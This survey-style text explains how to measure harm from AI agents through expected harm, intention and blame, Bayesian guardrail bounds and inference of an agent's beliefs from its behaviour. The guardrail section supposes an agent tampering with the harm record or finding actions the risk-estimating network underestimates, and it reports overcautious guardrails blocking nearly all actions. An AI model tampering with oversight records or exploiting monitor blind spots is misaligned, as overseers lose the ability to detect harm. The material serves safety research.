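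Averaging can obscure a small chance of a very bad outcome, so some philosophers and economists apply the word "catastrophic" to single outcomes or to risks. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* discusses several of their definitions. Martin Peterson counts an outcome as catastrophic if its utility is at or below some threshold. With a threshold of 3.9, the agent that yields 9 or 0 has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Ralph Keeney compares risks with the same expected number of deaths and calls the one with a smaller chance of more deaths more catastrophic. By his definition, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. If we apply his definition to losses of value instead of deaths, the last agent in the table is more catastrophic than the one above it. The definition doesn't rank risks whose expected losses differ.

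To apply Peterson's threshold, we have to decide what counts as one outcome. Stefánsson compares a train accident that killed 155 people in Kaprun, Austria, with 155 deaths in a hundred road accidents over four months. No single road accident would reach a threshold set for the train disaster. But if one decision to raise the speed limit caused them all, it would be natural to count them together. The same question arises for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions. Since we measure harm here by comparing policies, it makes sense to count everything that results from the agent's policy as one outcome.

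Knowing the chance of a catastrophe isn't enough to decide whether to accept the risk. Someone who maximises expected utility and has a utility of 7.8 for certain will risk falling to 0 for the chance of getting 9, if the risk is below 1 − 7.8/9, or about 13%. For the chance of getting 7.81, she will accept a risk of up to 1 in 781. Many people think no such risk is worth taking for so small a gain. Stefánsson (2021), in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, replies that we do take such risks, for example by crossing a road to pick up a £5 note.

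Stefánsson also shows that it is hard to refuse only the extreme gambles. Suppose all outcomes are ranked from worst to best in tiny steps, and someone with a middling outcome would accept some gamble between the outcomes one step better and one step worse. Suppose she would also always let the bad result of a gamble get one step worse if its probability fell far enough. Repeating this second trade leads her to accept some chance of the worst outcome for a one-step improvement. To avoid this, she has to draw a line between catastrophic outcomes and the rest, and refuse to let the bad result cross it, however small its probability becomes. Stefánsson finds a consistent set of principles that includes such a line, but two outcomes on either side of it may differ very little.

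An evaluator can leave that choice to others by reporting the chances of different levels of harm as well as the average. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as a "set of triplets". According to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, each triplet consists of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. For an agent, the consequence could be the degree of catastrophe in each scenario, and the evaluator could state the chance that it reaches 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The evaluator also needs to report these chances for the baseline, because ruin can happen without the agent. A 10% chance of ruin with the agent would be an improvement if the chance without it were 15%.

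## Calculating expected harm from an agent's beliefs and goals

The measures of harm and severity described so far start from a policy that the evaluator already knows. When an agent is about to start work somewhere new, nobody has yet seen what it does there, so the evaluator has to predict its policy from its beliefs and goals. The calculation has five steps:

1. Write the agent's beliefs as a world model, m, and its goal as a utility function, g.
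2. Find the policy with the highest expected utility according to m and g. Call this policy π(m, g).
3. Work out the results of π(m, g) and of the baseline policy in the evaluator's own model of the world, w.
4. Compare the two sets of results using the utility of the people affected and a chosen measure of harm. Call the answer h(π(m, g), w).
5. Repeat this for every combination of beliefs, goals and worlds that the evaluator considers possible, and average the answers.

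In symbols,

expected harm = Σ P(m, g, w) × h(π(m, g), w),

where P is the evaluator's probability for each combination. The agent's model and goal determine what it does. The evaluator's model and the affected people's utility determine how much harm that does.

### Two models that fit the same data

An example from Bellot and colleagues shows how much can depend on the agent's model. An AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 (unrelated to those discussed earlier). Whether a patient recovers depends on the treatment, her blood pressure (either 0 or 1) and unobserved factors that sort patients into five equally common types. The system is *grounded* in the setting where it learned, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct there. In that setting, treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 60%, so a system whose goal is to cure people gives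 everyone treatment 1.

Suppose the system then treats patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Patients of types 1 and 4 would have had that blood pressure anyway, but types 2, 3 and 5 would not, so the system has never seen how those three types respond to either treatment at that level. Bellot and colleagues write two sets of equations that agree about everything in the original setting but disagree about these three types. One set describes the real world. The other, which we can call the mistaken model, fits the system's experience just as well but is wrong about the new patients.

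The table shows who recovers when blood pressure is fixed at 1. Treatment 0 harms a patient who stays ill on it but would have recovered on treatment 1, the baseline.

| Patient type | Treatment 0, in truth | Treatment 1, in truth | Harm from treatment 0, in truth | Treatment 0, mistaken model | Treatment 1, mistaken model | Harm from treatment 0, mistaken model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ill | Cured | Yes | Ill | Cured | Yes |
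| 2 | Ill | Ill | No | Cured | Ill | No |
| 3 | Ill | Cured | Yes | Cured | Ill | No |
| 4 | Cured | Cured | No | Cured | Cured | No |
| 5 | Ill | Cured | Yes | Cured | Ill | No |
| Share cured or harmed | 0.2 | 0.8 | **0.6** | 0.8 | 0.4 | **0.2** |

An agent that holds the mistaken model expects treatment 0 to cure 80% of patients and treatment 1 to cure 40%, so it switches to treatment 0. If a cure has utility 1, the *believed harm*, calculated in the agent's own model, is 0.2, while the *actual harm* is 0.6. The value shortfall differs more, from −0.4 in the agent's model to 0.6 in reality.

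An agent that holds the true model gives treatment 1 and does no harm, because treatment 1 is the baseline. If the evaluator knows the true model and thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent holds the mistaken one, the expected harm is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.18. No agent in the example does exactly 0.18 harm, so the evaluator should also report the two possible harms, 0.6 and 0.

Step 2 assumes that the agent always picks the policy that is best under its own model. Bellot and colleagues also consider agents that reliably reject an option only if another seems better by more than some margin. The difference between the treatments is 0.4 under the mistaken model and 0.6 under the true one. With a margin of 0.5, the evaluator can still count on an agent with the true model to give treatment 1. An agent with the mistaken model might give either treatment, so expected harm could be anywhere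 from 0 to 0.18.

### The same beliefs with different goals

Now suppose the agent earns a commission each time it gives treatment 0, and values that commission at 0.7 of a cure. If it holds the true model, treatment 0 is worth 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 to it and treatment 1 is worth 0.8, so it gives treatment 0, knowing how many patients will lose a cure. Or suppose the agent wants patients to stay ill, perhaps because it works for a company that sells long-term care.

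| Agent's goal | Agent's model | Treatment chosen | Believed harm | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure patients | True | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure patients | Mistaken | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cure patients and earn commission | True | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cure patients and earn commission | Mistaken | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Keep patients ill | True | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Keep patients ill | Mistaken | 1 | 0 | 0 |

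In the last row, the agent means to do damage, but its false beliefs lead it to give the better treatment.

If there is a 30% chance that the agent holds the mistaken model, expected harm is 0.18 for the first goal, 0.6 for the second and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for the third. If the evaluator gives these goals probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and treats goals and beliefs as independent, overall expected harm is about 0.22. Nearly three quarters of that comes from agents with the first goal, which only want to cure people.

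All these figures use the patients' utility. Bellot and colleagues define an agent's perception of harm using the agent's own utility. By that definition, an agent that wants patients ill would perceive no harm in treatment 0, even if it knew that 60% of them would lose a cure. The definition could fairly describe the agent's attitude, but it would be a poor measure of harm to patients.

### Intended, foreseen and mistaken harm

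An actual harm of 0.6 appears four times in the table, for different reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test for whether an agent intended an outcome. Roughly, the agent intended it if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, though he foresees that he will.

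The formal version compares the agent's policy with an alternative. We choose a set of outcomes, each in particular circumstances, and fix them at what they would be under the agent's policy. If the alternative with those outcomes fixed has at least as much expected utility as the agent's policy with nothing fixed, the outcomes explain the agent's choice. The set must be minimal, to exclude side effects that weren't reasons for the choice. We calculate all expected utilities using the agent's own model.

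The agent that wants patients ill and holds the true model chooses treatment 0, which leaves 80% of them ill. If types 1, 3 and 5 were going to stay ill whatever the agent did, treatment 1 would also leave 80% ill, and the agent would have no reason to avoid it. It therefore intends the illness of those three types, who are exactly the patients it harms. It doesn't intend the illness of type 2, because those patients stay ill with either treatment.

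The result is different for the agent that earns a commission. If treatment 1 were sure to earn the commission, it would be worth 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 to the agent, more than the 0.9 it gets from treatment 0, so the agent intends to earn the commission. If types 1, 3 and 5 were instead sure to stay ill under treatment 1, that treatment would be worth only 0.2. The agent would still choose treatment 0, so it foresees this harm but doesn't intend it.

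The law sometimes holds such an agent responsible. Ward and colleagues capture what lawyers call *direct intent*, but *indirect intent* also covers side effects that are almost certain. Harm with a 60% chance of happening to one patient isn't almost certain, but an agent that treats ten patients this way has a 99.99% chance of harming at least one.

Harm can also come from a mistake. The agent that wants cures and has the mistaken model foresees that type 1 will lose a cure, but expects to cure types 3 and 5. Its actual harm is 0.6, of which it foresees 0.2. The other 0.4 comes from its mistake. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model. A well-known case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm illustrates why. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who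 turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

This definition builds on one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Their definition also depends on whether the agent would have acted differently if some outcome had been settled in advance, but it adds that the intended outcome must be the best one the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object with the case of a program that recommends videos and gets its highest score when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. The program can't make anyone fall asleep. Yet under the earlier definition, it intends only the viewing time that comes from people falling asleep, not the viewing time it gets by keeping them awake with addictive videos.

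Any test of whether an agent intends a harm depends on how the modeller divides up events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit a man whose body stops it. The person who diverts the trolley intends the man's death if the model uses one variable for both the collision and the death, but intends only the collision if the model uses separate variables. An evaluator who reports that a harm was foreseen but not intended therefore has to show the model as well.

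Classifying the harm helps to predict what will happen if the agent learns more, though it doesn't change the harm's size. If every agent in the table learned the true model, expected harm would fall from 0.18 to 0 for those that want cures. It would stay at 0.6 for those that earn a commission, and rise from 0.42 to 0.6 for those that want patients ill.

### Whose beliefs to use

The believed harm is the harm the agent knowingly accepts. It would be a bad substitute for the actual harm, and this is clearest for the value shortfall. An agent that maximises people's utility always expects its own policy to produce at least as much utility as the baseline, if it could have followed the baseline. Its value shortfall, calculated from its own beliefs, is therefore never above zero, however wrong those beliefs are.

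Marklund and colleagues have a related reason for defining catastrophic performance by the designer's beliefs. A designer may choose the prior (the probabilities held before seeing any data) and build it into the agent, although researchers often treat the prior as the agent's. The prior then helps produce the policy being evaluated. Marklund and colleagues therefore conclude that the probabilities should come from the designer or some third party.

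Because the designer doesn't know exactly which policy her work will produce, Marklund and colleagues average over the possible policies, much as step 5 averages over the agent's possible beliefs and goals. They allow the policy to depend on the real facts, because designers build in some of what they know. This affects the average when the evaluator is unsure of the facts too. Suppose she no longer knows which of the two medical models is true. She gives a 30% chance to the one labelled mistaken being correct after all, and a 30% chance to the agent holding it. If it is correct, treatment 0 does a harm of only 0.2. Expected harm then depends on how the agent's beliefs relate to the truth:

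- if the agent always holds the correct model, it is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06;
- if its beliefs are independent of the truth, it is 0.3 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.144;
- if it holds the model labelled mistaken only when that model is wrong, it is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

Besides estimating separately what the agent believes and what is true, the evaluator has to judge how likely the agent is to be right.

Measuring blame requires the beliefs that the agent ought to have had, which may differ from those it held. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame for a bad outcome by how much more likely the chosen action made it than an alternative would have. They set the measure to zero if the action made the outcome less likely, reduce it if the alternative would have been more burdensome for the agent, and take the largest value over all the alternatives. They warn against always using the agent's own probabilities,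 because a drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may think a drug safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings.

Under the mistaken model, treatment 0 lowers the chance of staying ill from 0.6 to 0.2, so an agent that holds this model deserves no blame. Under the true model, treatment 0 raises that chance from 0.2 to 0.8, so the degree of blame is 0.6 if the treatments cost the agent the same. But the agent could not have learned from its experience which model was true. A careful agent might have given the two models equal odds. The chance of staying ill would then be 0.5 with treatment 0 and 0.4 with treatment 1, and the degree of blame would be 0.1. An agent that wants cures prefers treatment 0 only if it gives the mistaken model a probability above 0.6, so the careful agent would have chosen treatment 1, and the harm comes from confidence that the data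 didn't justify.

### A bound on the probability of harm

The evaluator can be overconfident as well. She might want a limit on the probability of harm that is very likely to hold whichever world is real, rather than an average over possible worlds. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives such limits for use in a *guardrail*, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the risk is too high. Harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't. Each possible value of w in the calculation above is a *theory* of the world, which gives a probability for that event.

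Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee whose members' views all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The guardrail should go by the most worried member whose views are plausible enough. A majority vote could overrule a warning from the member who is right. Going by the most worried member of all would be safe, but that member's views may be very implausible.

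Plausibility here is a theory's *posterior*, its probability after seeing the data. This is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it gave to what actually happened. The main bound works as follows:

1. Choose δ, the acceptable chance that the bound fails, and choose α smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory.
2. Rank the theories by posterior. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it.
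3. Take the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is no higher than this figure, for every action and at every moment.

The proof relies on the fact that data seldom count heavily against the theory that produced them. Bengio and colleagues show that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior never rises on average. It therefore has at most a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ, because a greater chance would make it rise on average. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior always stays at or above δ times its prior. That is more than α, so the theory survives step 2.

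In the medical example, let harm be the event that a patient stays ill who would have recovered with treatment 1. Suppose the evaluator initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the true model and 0.8 to the mistaken one. Data from the original setting never change these probabilities, because both models predict the data equally well. The average probability of harm from treatment 0 is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28. With δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.01, so both models remain under consideration and the bound is 0.6. A guardrail that blocks any action with a harm probability above 0.5 would block treatment 0 if it used the bound but allow it if it used the average.

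Bengio and colleagues have a simpler bound for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It takes the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. After enough data, this is always at least the true probability of harm, though the result doesn't specify how much data is enough. The bound also requires that no two theories make the same predictions about the data, which the medical example violates. There, the product is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the true model and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the mistaken one. The bound would therefore be 0.2, a third of the real figure, however much data came in from the original setting. A third bound requires neither independent draws from a fixed distribution nor distinct predictions, but it divides the largest product by δ times the prior of the true theory. Here that gives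 0.16/0.01 = 16, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

The main bound also makes demanding assumptions. The true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero. To set α, the evaluator needs a lower limit on that prior without knowing which theory is true. She also has to compute the posteriors correctly, which is rarely feasible for realistic theories. The bound covers the probability of a harm but not its severity, though she could apply it separately to each level of severity.

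### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tried the bounds in a simulated game. An agent plays up to 25 rounds, picking one of ten slot machines each round. Any of ten features may be present in a machine, and a hidden list determines which ones count toward the reward. The reward is the number of those features the machine has, plus random noise. If a reward goes above a threshold, roughly the best machine's average reward, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent therefore has to seek high rewards without exceeding the threshold.

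The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 games. One used the main bound, one used the simpler bound although its assumptions didn't hold, and one averaged the probability of harm over all the theories. The fourth used the hidden list, which the others didn't have. When each guardrail allowed a risk of up to 10% per action, many games ended in an explosion even with the fourth guardrail. Taking a 10% risk 25 times gives about a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

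The results for the main bound depended heavily on α. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005. If α is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent earned very little. With intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With large values, the bound usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. In this game, the agent seems to have had to give up nearly everything it could have earned to get the guarantee, and larger values of α had no clear advantage over simple averaging. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

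They also consider an agent that interferes with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the record shows harm. Their predictions match until the record is first wrong, after which the data fit the second theory better. If α is small enough, both theories will probably remain after step 2 until that moment. The guardrail could then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering is harm under the true theory. In practice, though, the guardrail would use a neural network to estimate the risk, and the agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

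### Later proposals

The bound needs a prior over theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that keeps a posterior over theories and favours those that are simple and consistent with the data. Favouring simple theories helps to rank them, but it makes the bound harder to use if the true theory is complicated. If each extra binary digit in a theory's description halves its prior, a true theory that takes 100 digits to describe has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and α has to be smaller still. Almost any pessimistic theory could then remain after step 2.

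*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses abstaining from a prediction as its baseline. Designers describe a harmful event in ordinary language, and the system maintains several interpretations of the description. A guardrail withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm above that baseline by some threshold or more. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm.) With a threshold of 0.7 in natural logarithms, the guardrail would withhold a prediction that raised the risk from 1% to 2%, but allow one that raised it from 50% to 66%. The second prediction would add 16 times as much expected harm if the event is equally bad in both cases. The rule can therefore block a small increase in a low risk while allowing a much larger increase in a high one, which may not be what someone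 trying to minimise total harm would want.

*When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) contains another rule of this type. The decision-maker keeps a set of causal models that might be true and acts only if every one of them predicts a benefit on average. In the medical example, this rules out replacing treatment 1 with treatment 0, since only the mistaken model predicts a benefit. The chance that the decision-maker acts and does no good, or does harm, is then at most the chance that the true model is missing from the set. The share of actions that turn out badly can be higher than this, because the decision-maker does not act in every case. If the true model is missing 5% of the time and the decision-maker acts in only 10% of cases, up to half of the actions could be harmful. The guarantee from Bengio and colleagues has the same limitation. If a guardrail's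 bound fails in at most 5% of runs and the guardrail lets a particular action through in only 10% of runs, the bound could still fail in half of the runs where that action is let through.

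## Inferring beliefs and harm from observed behaviour

An evaluator can't calculate expected harm without some idea of what the agent believes and wants. In the medical example, the evaluator assumed a 30% chance that the agent held the mistaken model. The natural evidence for such a figure is the agent's past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues work out how much an observer can learn from an agent's decisions and their results without looking inside the agent.

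People already reason this way about animals. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description lets us guess how it will behave as the climate changes. Bellot and colleagues similarly attribute a world model to an agent. The model has to match what the agent does, but they don't claim that it describes how the agent really works.

### What the observer assumes

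Their basic results rest on four assumptions:

- The agent has a world model in the form of a structural causal model, and it makes whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to that model.
- The agent is *grounded* in the environment where the observer watches it. For every decision, its model gives each combination of results the same probability as it has in reality.
- The observer sees the utility that the agent is maximising, on a scale from 0 to 1.
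- The agent tries every decision at least occasionally, and the observer has unlimited data.

Grounding is a plausible assumption for an agent that learned by trial and error in the environment in question. But it is a limited kind of accuracy, because an agent could hold either of the two medical models and be grounded in the original setting.

Under these assumptions, the observer learns about the agent's beliefs from the results of its decisions. How often the agent chose each treatment hardly matters, as long as it tried both. The observer's conclusions therefore apply to any grounded agent with the same goal in the same environment.

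In the original setting, a grounded agent that wants cures will settle on treatment 1, so its choice is easy to predict until something in that setting changes.

### The preference gap

The *preference gap* between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, both calculated in the agent's own model of the new situation. If the gap is positive, the agent prefers the first decision. The observer doesn't know the agent's model, so she looks for the smallest gap across all models that fit the data. If that gap is positive, she can rule out the second decision. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if she can rule out the dangerous decision.

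Suppose, as before, that the new patients take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The observer knows how 40% of them respond, because their blood pressure would have been 1 anyway. As far as she can tell, anywhere from none to all of the other 60% might recover with a given treatment.

| | Already at 1 and cured | Lowest possible cure rate | Highest possible cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
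| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so an agent whose beliefs fit everything the observer has seen could expect treatment 1 to cure 40 fewer patients in every hundred than treatment 0. The smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so another such agent could expect treatment 1 to cure 80 more. Because both numbers are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Her data have still narrowed the range for treatment 1's lead over treatment 0 from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. The true lead is 0.6, and under the mistaken model it is −0.4, the lowest value in the range.

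The first theorem of Bellot and colleagues turns this reasoning into a test. If the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, and the agent knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment 0 exactly when

P₁(cured, pressure 1) − P₀(cured, pressure 1) > 1 − P(pressure 1),

where P₁ and P₀ are probabilities in the original setting under treatments 1 and 0. In other words, the lead of treatment 1 among patients already at the new blood pressure, as a share of all patients, has to exceed the share who were not at it. The lead can't be larger than the share who were at it, so the test always fails if they were less than half of the total.

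Suppose instead that 80% of patients had a blood pressure of 1, and that treatment 1 cured 90% of these and treatment 0 cured 50%. The lead is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which exceeds the required 0.2, so every grounded agent that wants cures will give treatment 1 to the new patients. If only 60% had that blood pressure, the lead would be 0.24, short of the required 0.4. The test is exact, because whenever it fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct a model that fits the data and favours treatment 0.

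The full theorem also covers an agent that sees something about the patient before deciding, such as whether she has headaches. Fixing blood pressure might change who has headaches, so the headache group could now include patients whose responses nobody has seen. If c stands for headaches and z for a blood pressure of 1, the lowest possible cure rate for a treatment in this group is

P(cured | c, z) × P(c, z) / (P(c, z) + 1 − P(z)).

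The denominator adds everyone who used to have a different blood pressure, as though they all joined the group and stayed ill. If a quarter of the 80% had headaches and responded like the rest, treatment 1 might cure as few as 45% of the new headache group and treatment 0 as many as 75%, so the observer can no longer rule out treatment 0 for these patients. If the feature is one that blood pressure can't affect, such as age, she can avoid the problem by applying the simple test to each age group.

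### More environments and unknown changes

The observer may have watched the agent in several environments. The second theorem covers the case where the agent is grounded in each of them and some of the variables that will change are already fixed. Suppose a new drug holds both blood pressure and heart rate at set values. The agent has worked in the original setting, in a clinic where a drug fixed only blood pressure, and in another where a drug fixed only heart rate. The data from each setting limit the same two quantities, which are the cure rates the two treatments would have in patients on the new drug.

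| Source of data | Cure rate with treatment 1 | Cure rate with treatment 0 | Smallest lead of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 0.20 to 0.90 | 0.02 to 0.72 | −0.52 |
| Clinic that fixes blood pressure | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.15 to 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Clinic that fixes heart rate | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.05 to 0.45 | −0.05 |
| All three | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.45 | **0.05** |

The observer can't rule out treatment 0 from any single environment, but she can from the three together. She takes the lower limit for treatment 1 from one clinic and the upper limit for treatment 0 from the other. Bellot and colleagues prove that an extra environment never widens the range, as long as the agent is grounded in each environment. Data from a clinic where the agent never worked don't help in this way, because its beliefs about that clinic may be false.

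These results require the agent and the observer to know what the change is. The third theorem concerns an agent that knows only that the causes of blood pressure have changed, not how. In that case the observer can't rule out any value of the gap from −1 to 1, whatever her data. The agent might believe, for example, that everyone's blood pressure has switched to the opposite value. Nobody has seen how any of these patients respond at that value, so the data fit a model in which treatment 0 cures everybody and treatment 1 cures nobody, and they fit the reverse equally well. When a drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1, by contrast, the data on patients who were already at 1 still apply.

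Partial knowledge of the change restores some of the link. Bellot and colleagues imagine that the agent moves to an older population, in which 90% of patients have a blood pressure of 1 instead of 40%, and that it knows this figure but not the reason for it. If all patients had that blood pressure, treatment 1 would cure at least 40 in every 100 and treatment 0 at most 80. Up to 10 of the 40 cured by treatment 1 might be outside the 90 who actually have that blood pressure, so it could cure as few as 30 of those 90. Treatment 0 could cure as many as 80 of them. The smallest possible lead of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then about −0.55. The smallest possible lead of treatment 0 is −1, a limit that holds whatever the agent decides. These limits are valid but may be looser than necessary.

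### When the assumptions hold only roughly

Real agents have slightly inaccurate beliefs and may pursue slightly different goals from the ones their designers intended. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the two gaps for the drug that fixes blood pressure at 1.

| What the observer assumes | Smallest lead of treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Smallest lead of treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
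| The agent is grounded and wants cures | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| It is approximately grounded and wants cures | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It is grounded and has a similar goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It is grounded and its goal could be anything | −1 | −1 |

*Approximate grounding* here means that, for each treatment, the agent's probability for any event in the original setting is within 0.1 of the true one. Such an agent could think treatment 1 is worse than treatment 0 by 55 percentage points, or better by 88. Bellot and colleagues found these figures by sampling sets of beliefs at random and taking the most extreme results, so the figures slightly understate the possible error. Shifting each probability by the full 0.1 gives −0.6 and −0.9.

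The third row describes an agent with a proxy goal, its own idea of a successful treatment. Whenever a patient recovers, there is at least a 90% chance that the agent counts the case as a success. The gaps here measure success by the agent's definition. The agent could expect treatment 1 to have a success rate 64 points lower than treatment 0, or 82 points higher.

This condition doesn't limit how often the agent counts a patient who is still ill as a success, so an agent that counted every result as a success would meet it. The smallest lead is therefore always 0.9 times some probability, minus 1, which can never be positive. The observer can't rule out a decision from this condition alone, however much data she has, and raising the 90% to 100% wouldn't help. If she could also assume that the agent counts at most 10% of ill patients as successes, the first gap would improve from −0.64 to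 −0.46, while the second would stay at −0.82.

### Perceived harm

An observer may also want to know what Bellot and colleagues call *perceived harm*. For an agent that wants cures, this is the believed harm calculated earlier, which is the share of patients the agent believes lose a cure they would have had under the baseline.

In the observed environment, a grounded agent believes the true success rates, b under the baseline and t under the chosen decision, so the limits derived earlier for trials apply:

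max(0, b − t) ≤ perceived harm ≤ min(b, 1 − t).

Bellot and colleagues give different limits, max(0, b + t − 1) and min(b, t), in both the preprint and the published version. Those are the limits for the share of patients who would recover under both decisions. Their proof correctly reduces perceived harm to the probability of recovering under the baseline and not under the chosen decision, but the formula then uses the chosen decision's success rate where it needs the failure rate. For example, if two treatments cure exactly the same 90% of patients, choosing one over the other harms nobody, yet the printed lower limit is 0.8.

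In the original medical setting, the two formulas happen to give the same result. With treatment 0 as the baseline, b = 0.4 and t = 0.6, so the perceived harm of treatment 1 is between 0 and 0.4. The true figure is 0.2, because only type 3 recovers with treatment 0 and stays ill with treatment 1. An agent that gives everyone treatment 1 would act the same way whether it believed that the treatment harms nobody or that it deprives two in every five patients of a cure.

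The observer can learn more if she sees what the agent does after the change. Suppose it gives treatment 0 to the patients whose blood pressure is fixed at 1, and the baseline is treatment 1. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the agent knows that 20% of patients were already at 1 and recover only with treatment 1, so its perceived harm is at least 0.2. Before seeing the choice, the observer could only say that perceived harm was at most 0.8, since the agent might have any belief about the 60% of patients whose responses it had never seen. But an agent that wants cures gives treatment 0 only if it expects that treatment to save at least as many patients as it harms. It must therefore believe that, among the unseen 60%, those who gain from treatment 0 outnumber those who lose by at least 20% of all patients. At most 20% of all patients can then be unseen patients who lose, so perceived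 harm is between 0.2 and 0.4. Since the actual harm is 0.6, the observer can conclude that the agent foresees some harm but underestimates how much.

### Perceived fairness

Bellot and colleagues apply the same approach to fairness, where they can infer much less from behaviour. They adapt a definition by Kusner and colleagues, who call a decision fair to someone if it would have turned out equally well for her had she belonged to a different group, such as the other sex. The *counterfactual fairness gap* is how much better the agent thinks a decision would have turned out, on average, for members of one group if they had belonged to the other. An agent regards its decisions as fair if this gap is zero for every decision in every situation.

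If a treatment cures 70% of women, the gap for women can be anything from −0.7, if none of them would have recovered as men, to 0.3, if all of them would have. Whatever the success rate, the range has a width of 1 and includes zero, so the observer can never conclude that the agent considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them close to fair.

An observer can put limits on the size of a harm more easily than on the effect of a patient's sex. The agent tries both decisions on the same kinds of patient, so the observer has a success rate for each, but nobody changes patients' sex and records the results. Men's cure rate can't replace the missing data, since men may differ from women in other ways that affect recovery. An experiment can sometimes supply that data. When a program screens job applications, for example, a researcher can change the name at random and see what difference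 that makes.

*Direct discrimination* is a less demanding notion. It compares the average result if everyone belonged to one group with the average result if everyone belonged to the other, while everything else the agent sees about them stays fixed. Bellot and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour limits what it could believe about this difference, but the limits always include zero. If men and women with the same record each make up 30% of cases, and the decision succeeds for 80% of those men and 50% of those women, the difference could be anywhere from −0.61 to 0.79. This range is narrower than it would be without data, but an observer still can't show that the agent believes it discriminates.

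### Goals of an agent that makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns its beliefs and goal into decisions. People often fail to do what is best by their own standards, and artificial agents may too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about an agent's goal from its behaviour without knowing how rational the agent is.

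They describe an agent by its *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and its *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and errors. The observer knows the environment and the whole policy, so she has nothing more to learn about what the agent does. She still can't recover the reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy.

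Take the agent that gives treatment 1 to everybody in the original setting. At least three descriptions fit:

- it wants patients to recover and chooses well;
- it wants patients to stay ill and always chooses the worst action for its purpose;
- it wants nothing and gives treatment 1 out of habit.

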